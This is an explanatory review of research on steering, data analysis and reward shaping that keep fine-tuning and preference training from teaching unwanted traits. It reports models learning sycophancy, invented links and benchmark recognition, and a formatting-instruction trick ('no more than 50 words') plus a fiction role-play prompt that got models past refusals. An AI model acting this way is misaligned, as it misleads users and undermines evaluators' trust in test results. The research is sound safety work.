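Suppose the training answers are full of flattery, and imitating them requires an activation of 5 along the flattery direction. The model starts at 1, so ordinary training would change the weights until the activation reached 5. If the vector supplies the missing 4, training doesn't need to change the weights to increase flattery, and the activation returns to 1 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies only 3, training changes the weights to supply the remaining 1, and the activation is 2 after the vector is removed.

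In practice, the trait often remains. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three open models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, this training raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait scores at strength 3, and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded without steering and at strength 3.

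| Model | Sycophancy left | Harmful requests, sycophancy data | Hallucination left | Harmful requests, hallucination data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed the models' refusals far more than their hallucinations. Most of the change in refusals had happened by a steering strength of 1.25, when the hallucination scores were still above 96%. Training on the hallucination data seems by itself to have weakened the models' refusals, and Tang's team suggests that the steering may largely have counteracted this.

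The side effect was helpful in that case, but not in others. With the sycophancy data, Llama became slightly easier to talk into harmful replies. Qwen2.5-14B's HarmBench result did not change, but its compliance with unsafe prompts on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Scores on a general-knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

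Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training instead of supplying it. If the pirate direction is (0, 1), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). CAFT makes this edit both when the model computes its predictions and when the gradient flows back. Later layers therefore can't lower the loss by reading the concept from the edited activation, as they could if only the gradient were edited. Training could still use related directions that the developer failed to remove.

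In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on data that combined a wanted and an unwanted trait, as in the pirate example. In one of their nine setups, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned in general, which can happen after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They then asked the model unrelated questions, and a judge model scored the answers for both traits.

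Among the existing methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best trade-offs on average across the nine setups, and CAFT did worse. In three further tests drawn from the nine, a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait, for instance because the model refused to write hate speech. In these tests, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, CAFT was slightly better, and preventative steering worked in two of the three.

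Riché's team used a steering strength of 5, higher than any in Tang's experiments. But the two teams built their vectors differently, so the numbers may not be comparable.

The team's own method worked in all three difficult setups. They first train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to show the unwanted trait. They then attach it, frozen, while the model learns from the mixed data, and remove it afterwards. Its average results were better than those of the existing methods, but the confidence intervals were too wide to say by how much, and the team ran the comparison itself.

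Inoculation prompting can also leave the trait in the model, where it can return when a prompt resembles the original instruction. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt negating the instruction could bring the trait back. A model inoculated with "Talk like a pirate" might start talking like a pirate when a user asks it not to. The basic version of their adapters caused fewer and weaker relapses.

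### Choosing what learns, and from which data

Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which data. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), the developer gives each document or token a mask, which is a set of multipliers, usually 0 or 1, for the gradients in different parts of the network. If a pirate token produces a gradient of 4 for part A and 2 for part B, multipliers of 0 and 1 leave A unchanged and let B learn from the token as usual. The mask doesn't change the activations, so the model's prediction for that token stays the same.

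Projection tries to stop the model from learning the accent anywhere, while routing lets it learn the accent in part B. Part B can lower the loss on pirate words, and if most of the accent ended up there, a developer could try switching that part off.

The pirate example is hard to label. "Arrr" could go to B and "four" to A, but in "two and two be four" the word "be" belongs to both the sum and the accent. Somebody also has to label the data. In principle, SAE features could supply the labels and split a single token's gradient between its concepts, which a mask that treats the token as a unit can't do.

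Patterning changes how much each piece of training data counts. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, begin with numerical measurements of the network's internal structure. For each piece of data, they estimate how much every measurement would shift if training gave that piece slightly more weight. They call these estimates susceptibilities and collect them in a matrix χ. A small change dh in the data weights then changes the measurements by

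dμ = χ dh

To produce a desired change, they run the equation backwards:

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change to the data. Suppose one unit of extra weight on legal text raises the first measurement by 2, one unit on recipes raises the second by 0.5, and neither has any other effect. Raising only the second measurement by 1 then takes two extra units of recipes and no legal text.

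Wang and Murfet tried this on a language model with three million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a group of components that continues repeated phrases. For example, after "the cat … the", the model predicts "cat". They multiplied the weight of the tokens most closely tied to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. At 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. At 4, it formed sooner, and the models often had three of the circuit's key attention heads instead of the usual one or two.

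A second experiment involved choosing between two rules that fit the same data. Small networks learned to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid sequence was properly nested and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly just by counting. A sequence such as "))((" shows which rule a network learned, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

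Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data. On the original version, average accuracy on these revealing sequences was 0.310, because most networks had learned to count. Adding examples chosen to make the nesting rule more complex to represent lowered the average to 0.004, and all 100 networks counted. Adding different examples, meant to make counting more complex, raised it from 0.310 to 0.497.

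The second intervention worked for an unexpected reason. By the researchers' complexity measure, the new examples made both rules simpler, but they simplified the nesting rule much more. Wang and Murfet suggest that their equation, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may break down for changes this large. Even so, the experiment shows that reweighting data can change how a network generalises when every candidate rule already gets the training data right.

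Patterning takes a numerical target, gradient routing takes labelled data, and CAFT takes a set of directions to remove. Preventative steering comes closest to working from a written description. A developer could already use it on the pirate problem by building a persona vector from the description "talks like a pirate" and adding it while the model trains on the maths. However, this would only address a persistent trait, not a complaint about one answer.

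### Learning from the comment directly

A language model can read a complaint and revise its answer without an SAE. Self-distillation trains the model to behave as it would if it had read the complaint. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called SDPO.

The model first answers a question and receives feedback. The software then adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each point in its original answer. For each possible token, the training signal is

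log [ π(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / π(token | question, answer so far) ]

In one of the team's examples, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Recalculating the token probabilities with this feedback lowers them at the place in the code where the answer went wrong. If feedback cuts a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the signal is log(0.2/0.9), or about −1.5. If the probability stays the same, the signal is zero. Training makes a token more likely when its signal is positive and less likely when it is negative.

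For the complaint about pirates, this method should produce a negative signal on "Arrr" and almost none on "four". This would achieve much of what Goodfire hopes to achieve by splitting the gradient, without a dictionary of features or a selection algorithm.

Hübotter's team tested SDPO mainly on programming, where the feedback was error messages and failed tests. They compared it with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that gives every token in an answer the same signal, based on the reward for the whole answer. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on 131 contest problems and its average score on other tests of instruction-following, writing and knowledge.

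| Training | Programming | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers written with feedback | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4% |

SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. But much of its advantage depended on having successful solutions, which a complaint doesn't supply. When another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the software included that solution in the prompt. After 60 training steps, SDPO reached 48.3% with both error messages and solutions, but 39.9% with error messages alone.

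The method also relies on the model understanding what the feedback implies. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO would work for open-ended writing, where no test can confirm that an answer is right, so it remains untested on comments about tone.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proposes a related method. The model writes a second answer after reading a critique, and training makes it more likely to give that improved answer on the first attempt. The method may suit a comment such as "you buried the answer under two paragraphs of history", because the second answer can be structured differently from the start.

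Both methods learn from how the model responds to the comment, so they have no separate way to detect that the model is also learning something nobody complained about. The best argument for Goodfire's approach is that a feature-by-feature view of the update might reveal, for example, that training on the pirate text was also making the model more flattering.

A fair test would give each method the same pirate maths and the same complaint, then measure accuracy on new problems, the accent in answers to unrelated questions, and any changes in other traits. Neither Goodfire's essay nor the papers on self-distillation report such a test.

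## Predicting what preference data will teach

Learning from a written comment starts with someone noticing a problem. With preference data, the people training a model may not know what problems to look for, because a dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs and nobody reads them all. In 2024, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues studied what models had learned from feedback after training was over. Newer methods analyze the data to find out what it teaches, ideally before training starts.

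*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt. It analyses Dolci, the open dataset that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used to train its Olmo 3 models. Dolci's preference set has about 260,000 pairs. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers, then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting SFT model. If a feature is consistently stronger in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, DPO may teach it to the model.

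### Starting from a feature of the answers

The team built two pipelines. The feature-conditioned one starts from a concept in the answers, such as refusing, and finds the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it.

1. The software runs the SAE over both answers in every pair and records the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. It groups features that tend to be active on the same texts, because an SAE often splits one behaviour into many narrow features. This produced 814 feature clusters.
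3. It groups the pairs by the features that appear in either answer, adding the chosen and rejected answers together. This produced 512 data clusters, with a median of about 400 pairs.
4. For each feature cluster, it subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, then compares the average difference inside a data cluster with the average outside it.

The third step groups pairs by topic and ignores which answer won. Suppose two pairs both involve graphic content, but the refusal won in one and lost in the other. This step puts them in the same cluster, and the software can then measure which side usually won. If it had grouped the pairs by which side won, every cluster would show a strong preference because of how it was built.

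To score a pair in the fourth step, the software counts a feature as present in an answer if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens. A feature present only in the chosen answer counts as +1, and one present only in the rejected answer counts as −1. Here is a made-up pair, scored on a cluster of five features related to playing along with a fictional scenario:

| Feature | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Count |
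|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0% | +1 |
| B | 3% | 0.5% | +1 |
| C | 4% | 6% | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0% | +1 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The pair's score is the average count, 3/5 = +0.6. If the average score is also +0.6 for all the pairs in one data cluster, and +0.1 for the pairs outside it, the effect is

Δ = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

Subtracting the outside average removes trends shared by the whole dataset. For example, chosen answers may be longer in general, which gives many features a better chance of appearing in them. Without the subtraction, a data cluster could look unusual when it only shared this trend. But the subtraction also gives a preference of equal strength everywhere an effect of zero, even though DPO may well teach it. Finding such a preference requires checking the raw scores too.

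The split-half check then tests whether the effect depends on a few unusual pairs. The software divides the dataset into even and odd rows and calculates the effect in each half. Effects of 0.55 and 0.45 pass because they have the same sign, while 0.9 and −0.1 fail. By default, the software ranks the effects that pass by the smaller of the two values, which is 0.45 in the first example.

This test is lenient. Effects measured in two halves of pure noise would agree in sign about half the time. Before the software discards the smallest clusters, 814 feature clusters combined with 512 data clusters give more than 400,000 effects to examine. Ranking by the smaller effect moves most chance agreements down the list. Even a stable effect describes the data, and the model might not learn it.

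### Starting from a kind of prompt

Refusals might win more often across a dataset because people prefer them for dangerous requests, which would be a useful safeguard, or because people prefer them for ordinary requests for advice, which would be a nuisance. The prompt-conditioned pipeline starts from what the user asked so that it can separate such cases.

The method clusters features that are active on the same prompts, and separately clusters features whose strength changes in similar ways between rejected and chosen answers. For each prompt cluster, it takes the pairs whose prompts match most strongly and checks whether their chosen answers shift in an unusual direction compared with the rest of the dataset. This produces hypotheses such as "when the user proposes a theory of physics, the chosen answer contains more praise".

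GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, describes the clusters from examples. A person browses the descriptions in a viewer and opens the underlying pairs. The pipeline narrows down which pairs to read, but a person still has to read them.

### What the R² figures measure

To test the predictions, Bhalla's team trained the SFT model on Dolci with ordinary DPO. They gave prompts from Dolci to the model before and after this training, ran the SAE over its answers and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. They then compared these changes with the ones they had predicted from the pairs.

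The feature-conditioned predictions had an R² of 0.9, and the prompt-conditioned ones had an R² of 0.58. An R² of 0.9 means that a straight line relating the predictions to the observed changes accounts for 90% of the variation in those changes. Predictions can have a high R² and still be the wrong size. For example, predictions of 1, 2 and 3 followed by changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have an R² of 1.

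Goodfire's summary of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, cites only the 0.9 figure and presents it as accuracy in predicting behaviours. But the prompts came from the training dataset, so the figure doesn't show how well the method predicts answers to new kinds of request. The same SAE supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so both would miss any change it couldn't represent.

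A simple count of bold text in chosen and rejected answers might also predict how much bold text the trained model writes, so a high R² doesn't prove that an SAE is necessary. The SAE's advantage is that it supplies thousands of features to count without anyone having to think of them.

The lower figure matters more for the strangest discoveries because most of them came from the prompt-conditioned pipeline. Bhalla and colleagues expected that pipeline to do worse, since its prompt clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

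### What Dolci contained

The feature-conditioned pipeline found pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. In one pair, the prompt describes a world called Cyberia where real ethics don't apply, and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses.

The trained model behaved similarly. When a user asked for help with a thriller about a character with an illegally modified handgun, the SFT model refused and redirected the user, while the DPO model tried to comply. On standard benchmarks, DPO made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters more willing to answer harmful requests, although the team trained the largest on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals, which users would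 partly welcome.

The prompt-conditioned pipeline led to four narrower behaviours, all of which increased after DPO:

- **Invented links.** Asked for resources on a sensitive topic, the model added many more web links. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that almost none were real, so they used the number of links as their measure of hallucination.
- **Praise for nonsense physics.** The model flattered users who sent profound-sounding but meaningless physics questions. The SFT model had answered them neutrally.
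- **Odd fan fiction.** One cluster consisted of requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen answers wrote the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely declined. After DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.
- **Recognising tests.** The model got better at naming the benchmark a question came from, which could make its later test scores less trustworthy.

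Broad sycophancy benchmarks did not detect the physics result, because scores were already high before DPO and barely changed. The fan fiction is harmless by comparison, but it is better evidence that unexpected effects can be discovered, because nobody would have written a test for it, while developers already knew to check for weakened refusals.

Bhalla's team selected these cases as some of the most interesting and egregious, so they don't show how often a suspicious cluster leads to a visible change in the model. The cause of each behaviour is also less certain than its match with the data suggests. When the team filtered out the fan-fiction pairs before DPO, the model still became somewhat more willing to write the stories. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of similar examples, and DPO may have amplified what the model had learned from them. Interventions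 during training reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant.

Planting a behaviour in the data gives a cleaner test, because the researchers know what to look for. Goodfire altered about 5% of the data so that the answers in it kept mentioning goblins, and the trained model then mentioned them in about half its answers. According to Goodfire, the pipeline identified the goblins and the team removed their effect. According to the paper, however, the researchers built the goblin direction from examples they had generated for that purpose. Removing the effect therefore doesn't show that they could have found a behaviour they didn't already know about.

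Ai2 (2026) published its own account of the work in September. It describes Goodfire's experiments and quotes two of the researchers, but reports no attempt by Ai2 to repeat the experiments. It explains that the project was possible because Ai2 releases the individual pairs, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes, so Goodfire could change one part of the process and measure the result. Anyone can look up the fish stories in Dolci, but outsiders cannot see the preference data behind most commercial chatbots.

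### Reading the votes without the model

A method from outside Goodfire shows how much researchers can learn from the data without the model that will train on it. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used text embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to summarise a text's meaning. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one embedding from the other, then trained an SAE on the differences. The SAE had only 32 features, of which about four were active for each pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of that feature.

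An LLM described each feature from a handful of pairs. A second LLM then used the description to judge 300 other pairs, and the team dropped any feature whose description did not match its values. Finally, they estimated how each feature affected the result:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. Including ℓ prevents a feature from looking popular merely because it occurs in longer answers. A positive β means people tended to choose the answer with more of the feature.

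The first two steps don't use the votes, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to rate the answers, to see which preferences the dataset could measure. For instance, if both answers in every pair are equally formal, the votes can't reveal a preference about formality.

Movva's team analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table shows some of the effects on an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

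| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness) | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
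| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (upvotes on comments) | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Visitors to LMArena penalised refusals, including proper refusals of toxic requests, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred them. Developers often mix such datasets, so a model may receive contradictory lessons about safety. Together with Goodfire's findings, the LMArena result suggests that rewarding compliance with harmful requests is a common flaw in preference data, not limited to Dolci.

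A feature can also predict votes without being what people cared about. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the sustainability result. The researchers read the pairs and found that answers often brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A model trained on these votes could still learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

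The 32 features predicted the votes with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model the team fine-tuned for the purpose. Random guessing scores 0.5, so the features achieved roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The team also checked the features against written explanations that some raters had given for their choices. An LLM judge matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features.

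To test the refusal finding, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. It picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench 2, up from 8.9% before the swap. Guessing would score 25%. The model's other abilities did not change significantly. The 37% safety gain in the paper's abstract refers to this increase of 37 percentage points in the reward model's accuracy. The team did not train a chatbot to see whether its answers became safer.

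A dictionary that summarises an entire dataset with only 32 features is likely to miss something as rare as the pond stories. The team found that a dictionary of 128 features produced three times as many distinct features for Community Alignment, though a larger share of its features were redundant. Goodfire's 814 clusters cover much more but also leave a person with much more to review.

### Working back from a bad behaviour

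When training has already produced a bad behaviour, the task is to find the preference pairs responsible. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this for OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when the user added a formatting instruction. It refused every time it was asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request included "(no more than 50 words)". Before DPO, it refused both requests.

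Xiao and Aranguri took prompts where the two versions behaved differently and ran both answers through the earlier one. As with persona vectors, the difference between the average activations gives a direction, here for the change in behaviour:

b = activation(answer after DPO) − activation(answer before DPO)

They averaged b over 150 prompts. For each training pair they calculated a similar difference:

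d = activation(chosen answer) − activation(rejected answer)

They then ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of b and d but not their lengths. If b is (3, 4), a pair with d = (6, 8) scores 1 because it points the same way, one with (4, −3) scores 0, and one with (−3, −4) scores −1. The actual scores ran from about −0.63 to 0.59. In all five top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one declined.

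Ranking by similarity doesn't prove that a pair caused anything, so the researchers changed the data and repeated DPO. They measured harmful answers to 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
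| Swap the labels on those 30,000 | 78% | The same, and slightly worse at maths |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No significant change in maths |

The success of swapping suggests that many of the labels were wrong. GPT-4o had graded the candidate answers against a rubric, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily score a harmful answer of the requested length above a refusal.

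The last result is harder to interpret because each ranking method picked a different set of four models. The 84% therefore doesn't show that these four were uniquely responsible.

Unlike the Dolci pipelines, this method requires that someone has already noticed a trained model misbehaving. Xiao and Aranguri also tried grouping prompts and training pairs by similarity without choosing a behaviour in advance. They found harmful compliance among the groups, but don't claim that this would have led them to the specific trick with formatting instructions.

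### Would an LLM find the same things by reading?

Goodfire argues that an LLM reading the pairs would have to guess what the model will learn, whereas Goodfire's pipelines measure it. Its summary includes no comparison to support this. The other two projects provide some evidence, but neither tests the claim directly.

Movva's team compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which looks for written principles that explain a preference dataset. It prompts an LLM to suggest a principle that might explain the choice in each pair, then groups the suggestions and tests them on the data. Each method proposed ten features for each of five datasets. 43 of the 50 features from Movva's method were statistically significant predictors of the votes, compared with 28 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

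The LLM-based method missed the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. It also tended towards broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity, while the SAE found specific ones. But on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, its features did better than the SAE's when both sets were included in the same regression. The failure on LMArena isn't a limit of LLMs in general, since Zeng and colleagues, whom Movva's team cites, prompted LLMs to describe the data, clustered the results, and also found many votes there at odds with safety.

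This comparison supports using SAEs to organise a dataset, but not Goodfire's more specific claim. Movva's SAE used embeddings from an unrelated model and still found the preference against refusals, so at least for a pattern that common, the analysis didn't need representations from the model that would be trained on the data.

Xiao and Aranguri compared a probe on the model's own activations with two other methods for choosing which preference pairs to remove. For one, they had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both answers in every pair and ranked the pairs by the difference. The other was based on gradients. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the probe's ranking reduced harmful answers the most, but both alternatives did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals.

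The researchers put the cost of ranking the dataset at about $30 for the probe, $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the LLM judge. The $30 excludes finding the 150 prompts that define the probe. To find them, the researchers took 8,000 prompts and had each version of the model generate 100 answers per prompt with the formatting instruction and 100 without it. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the LLM judge didn't need them. For someone investigating a single behaviour, the LLM judge could easily be the cheapest option.

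The judge in that experiment was told what to look for. Without that guidance, an LLM reading a single pair of pond stories would find only a silly request. The pattern appears when someone groups a few hundred similar pairs and notices that the same kind of response is consistently preferred. An LLM could write a short description of every pair, and ordinary software could use the descriptions to group the pairs and count the preferences. Goodfire's pipeline already relies on an LLM to describe its clusters, so this approach differs only in what it uses to group the pairs.

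Reading the data through the model should help most when the data rewards opposite behaviors. OLMo 2's training set contained some groups of pairs that rewarded harmful compliance and others that rewarded refusal, and the model became more compliant overall. Counting the pairs on each side might not show which behavior a particular model will learn, or whether it will apply that behavior only to requests with a word limit. Goodfire's measurements might predict this better than counting. Testing that would require running both approaches on the same data and checking their predictions against the trained model.

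## Changing what preference training teaches

The simplest way to fix a fault in a preference dataset is to delete the pairs responsible, but a pair that rewards invented links may also reward thoroughness, and DPO on Dolci does raise benchmark scores. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for ways to stop a model from learning one behavior while keeping the rest of what the data teaches. They compared ordinary DPO with four interventions, which change the data, the prompt, the activations or the reward during training.

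All four are meant to "explain away" the unwanted concept. The phrase comes from probability, where learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain a less likely explanation for wet grass. If something outside the weights already accounts for the emojis in the preferred answers, training should shift the weights less towards using emojis.

### How a reward tilts a model

Preference training looks for a policy π that earns a high reward r without moving far from its starting point π₀. It maximises

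Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where each sum runs over every possible answer y to a prompt. The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy drifts. Putting everything inside one logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between the policy and a distribution proportional to the expression in square brackets. It is largest when the two match, so the best policy is

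π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Mathematicians call this an exponential tilt.

Suppose β is 1 and a model has two equally likely answers that differ only in an emoji, which adds 0.7 to the reward. The table shows what happens if the developer subtracts the emoji's score from the reward before training.

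| Score subtracted | Reward left for the emoji | Factor exp(r) | Probability of the emoji answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.7 | 2.01 | 67% |
| Once | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Twice | −0.7 | 0.50 | 33% |

Subtracting the score once removes the incentive to use emojis and leaves the model unchanged. Subtracting it twice teaches the model to avoid emojis, even though the data favours them. With a smaller β, the reward changes the model more. At β = 0.5, the original reward would raise the probability of the emoji answer to 80%.

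DPO has no explicit reward, but the labels imply one. If people choose the emoji answer in 67 of 100 comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-odds of that answer have risen by log(67/33), or about 0.7. This figure assumes perfect optimisation. Bhalla's team made only one pass through the preference data, so a real run may not reach it.

Real preferences depend on many things at once. Bhalla and colleagues write the reward as a sum with one term for each concept, such as correctness, brevity and emojis. Subtracting the emoji term leaves the others intact only if the concepts are independent and the detector responds only to emojis. Suppose bold text also has a reward of 0.7, and the developer wants to keep that reward. A detector that responds equally to bold text and emojis would cancel both rewards, so bold text would stay at 50% instead of rising to 67%.

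### Four ways to remove the incentive

Reward shaping follows the arithmetic most directly. The software scores both answers in a pair for the concept, using an SAE feature, a probe or a difference-in-means vector, and adds the gap to the DPO loss:

−log σ( βΔ + λ[s(chosen) − s(rejected)] )

Here Δ is the policy's shift towards the chosen answer, relative to the frozen copy, and λ sets the strength of the correction. When the chosen answer has more emojis, a positive λ makes the quantity in the outer brackets larger, as though the policy had already learned part of the preference. Training on that pair then changes the policy less. A negative λ does the opposite and strengthens the concept.

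Activation steering applies the idea of preventative steering to DPO. The software adds the emoji vector to the policy's activations but not to the frozen copy's, so the policy favours the emoji answer more than the copy does before its weights have changed. Steering away from a concept instead creates a deficit that training has to make up, so developers can also use steering to strengthen a trait they want.

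In inoculation prompting, as in the earlier pirate example, an instruction provides the head start. For emojis, the team instructed the model to use them liberally and add no other formatting. They used this instruction only for pairs in which at least one answer contained an emoji, and gave it only to the policy.

How training changes the weights depends on the strength of the instruction. In the invented example, an instruction that raises the probability of the emoji answer from 50% to 67% increases its log-odds by 0.7, exactly the amount needed to match the labels, so the weights need not change. If the instruction raises the probability to 90%, the log-odds rise by 2.2, which is 1.5 too much. Training then compensates by making emojis less likely, and without the instruction the probability would fall to about 18%, assuming the correction carries over fully to ordinary prompts.

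Data filtering removes the parts of the training data that teach an unwanted preference. A developer can drop whole pairs, or keep them and leave individual tokens out of the loss, so that the model isn't trained to predict an emoji but still learns from the words around it. Filtering can keep the model from learning a preference but can't teach it the opposite one, so it can return the emoji answer in the table to 50% but can't lower it to 33%.

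### Traits planted on purpose

Bhalla's team first tested the interventions on five unwanted traits they had planted in Dolci: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, a refusal to take sides on contested questions, and the habit of mentioning goblins. For about 5% of the prompts in the preference set, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a new pair in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one didn't.

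They also rewrote about 87,000 answers in the supervised fine-tuning data, because DPO mostly amplifies what a model already does, and there is little to amplify if the model never mentions goblins. The team found that looser DPO settings could also instil a trait, but they weakened the model's other abilities.

After this training, the model mentioned goblins in about half its answers. When asked to explain the lung disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, it described sneaky goblins making clumps inside a pillow. After DPO with reward shaping, it described clumps of cells instead.

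Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the planted traits substantially, although the size of the reduction varied. Token filtering worked less well on broader traits such as formality, which shows in the word choice and structure of every sentence. For the goblin trait, by contrast, filtering out the word "goblin" removes most of the evidence.

Suppressing a style doesn't necessarily improve the answer. In a related test, the team trained a model to hedge excessively. In one published sample, a user asked about a legal case involving forged testimony from doctors and the banning of marijuana. The hedging model offered a heavily qualified answer about a 1944 report on cannabis. With reward shaping, the model dropped most of the hedges and named "United States v. Dudley and Stephens", but the real Dudley and Stephens case was an English murder trial about cannibalism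 at sea.

Methods that work on planted traits may not work on faults that arise by accident. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models with one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The ability of four interpretability tools to reveal a quirk still depended heavily on the training method. Quirks mixed into the model's original DPO data were often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards.

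Bhalla's goblins went through the normal training stages, which is more realistic. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted answers and the separate examples that defined the direction, which probably helped the two match. The resulting detectors were nearly perfect, with AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00. A developer who finds an accidental fault has to build the detector from examples that may resemble the real data less closely.

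### Formatting: one style or all of them

Ordinary DPO on Dolci makes Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, emojis, tables, em dashes and horizontal lines in its answers. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one of these at a time. A simple text search can count them, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. The team reported each result as a recovery percentage, where 0% means the model used the style as often as after ordinary DPO and 100% means its use had returned to the level before DPO.

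Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, usually with little loss of accuracy. However, the team based this ranking on the styles they had not targeted, so a method did well if suppressing bold text also reduced emojis and tables. The ranking is useful to a developer who wants less of all these styles, but not to one who wants to remove emojis and keep tables.

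A separate comparison of targeted and untargeted styles confirmed that almost every method had strong side effects. The linear probes behaved like detectors of decoration in general, even though the team had trained each probe with counterexamples from one other style.

SAE features were more selective, but they reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla's team used one feature for each style, which may have missed cases that other features represent, such as bold text in LaTeX.

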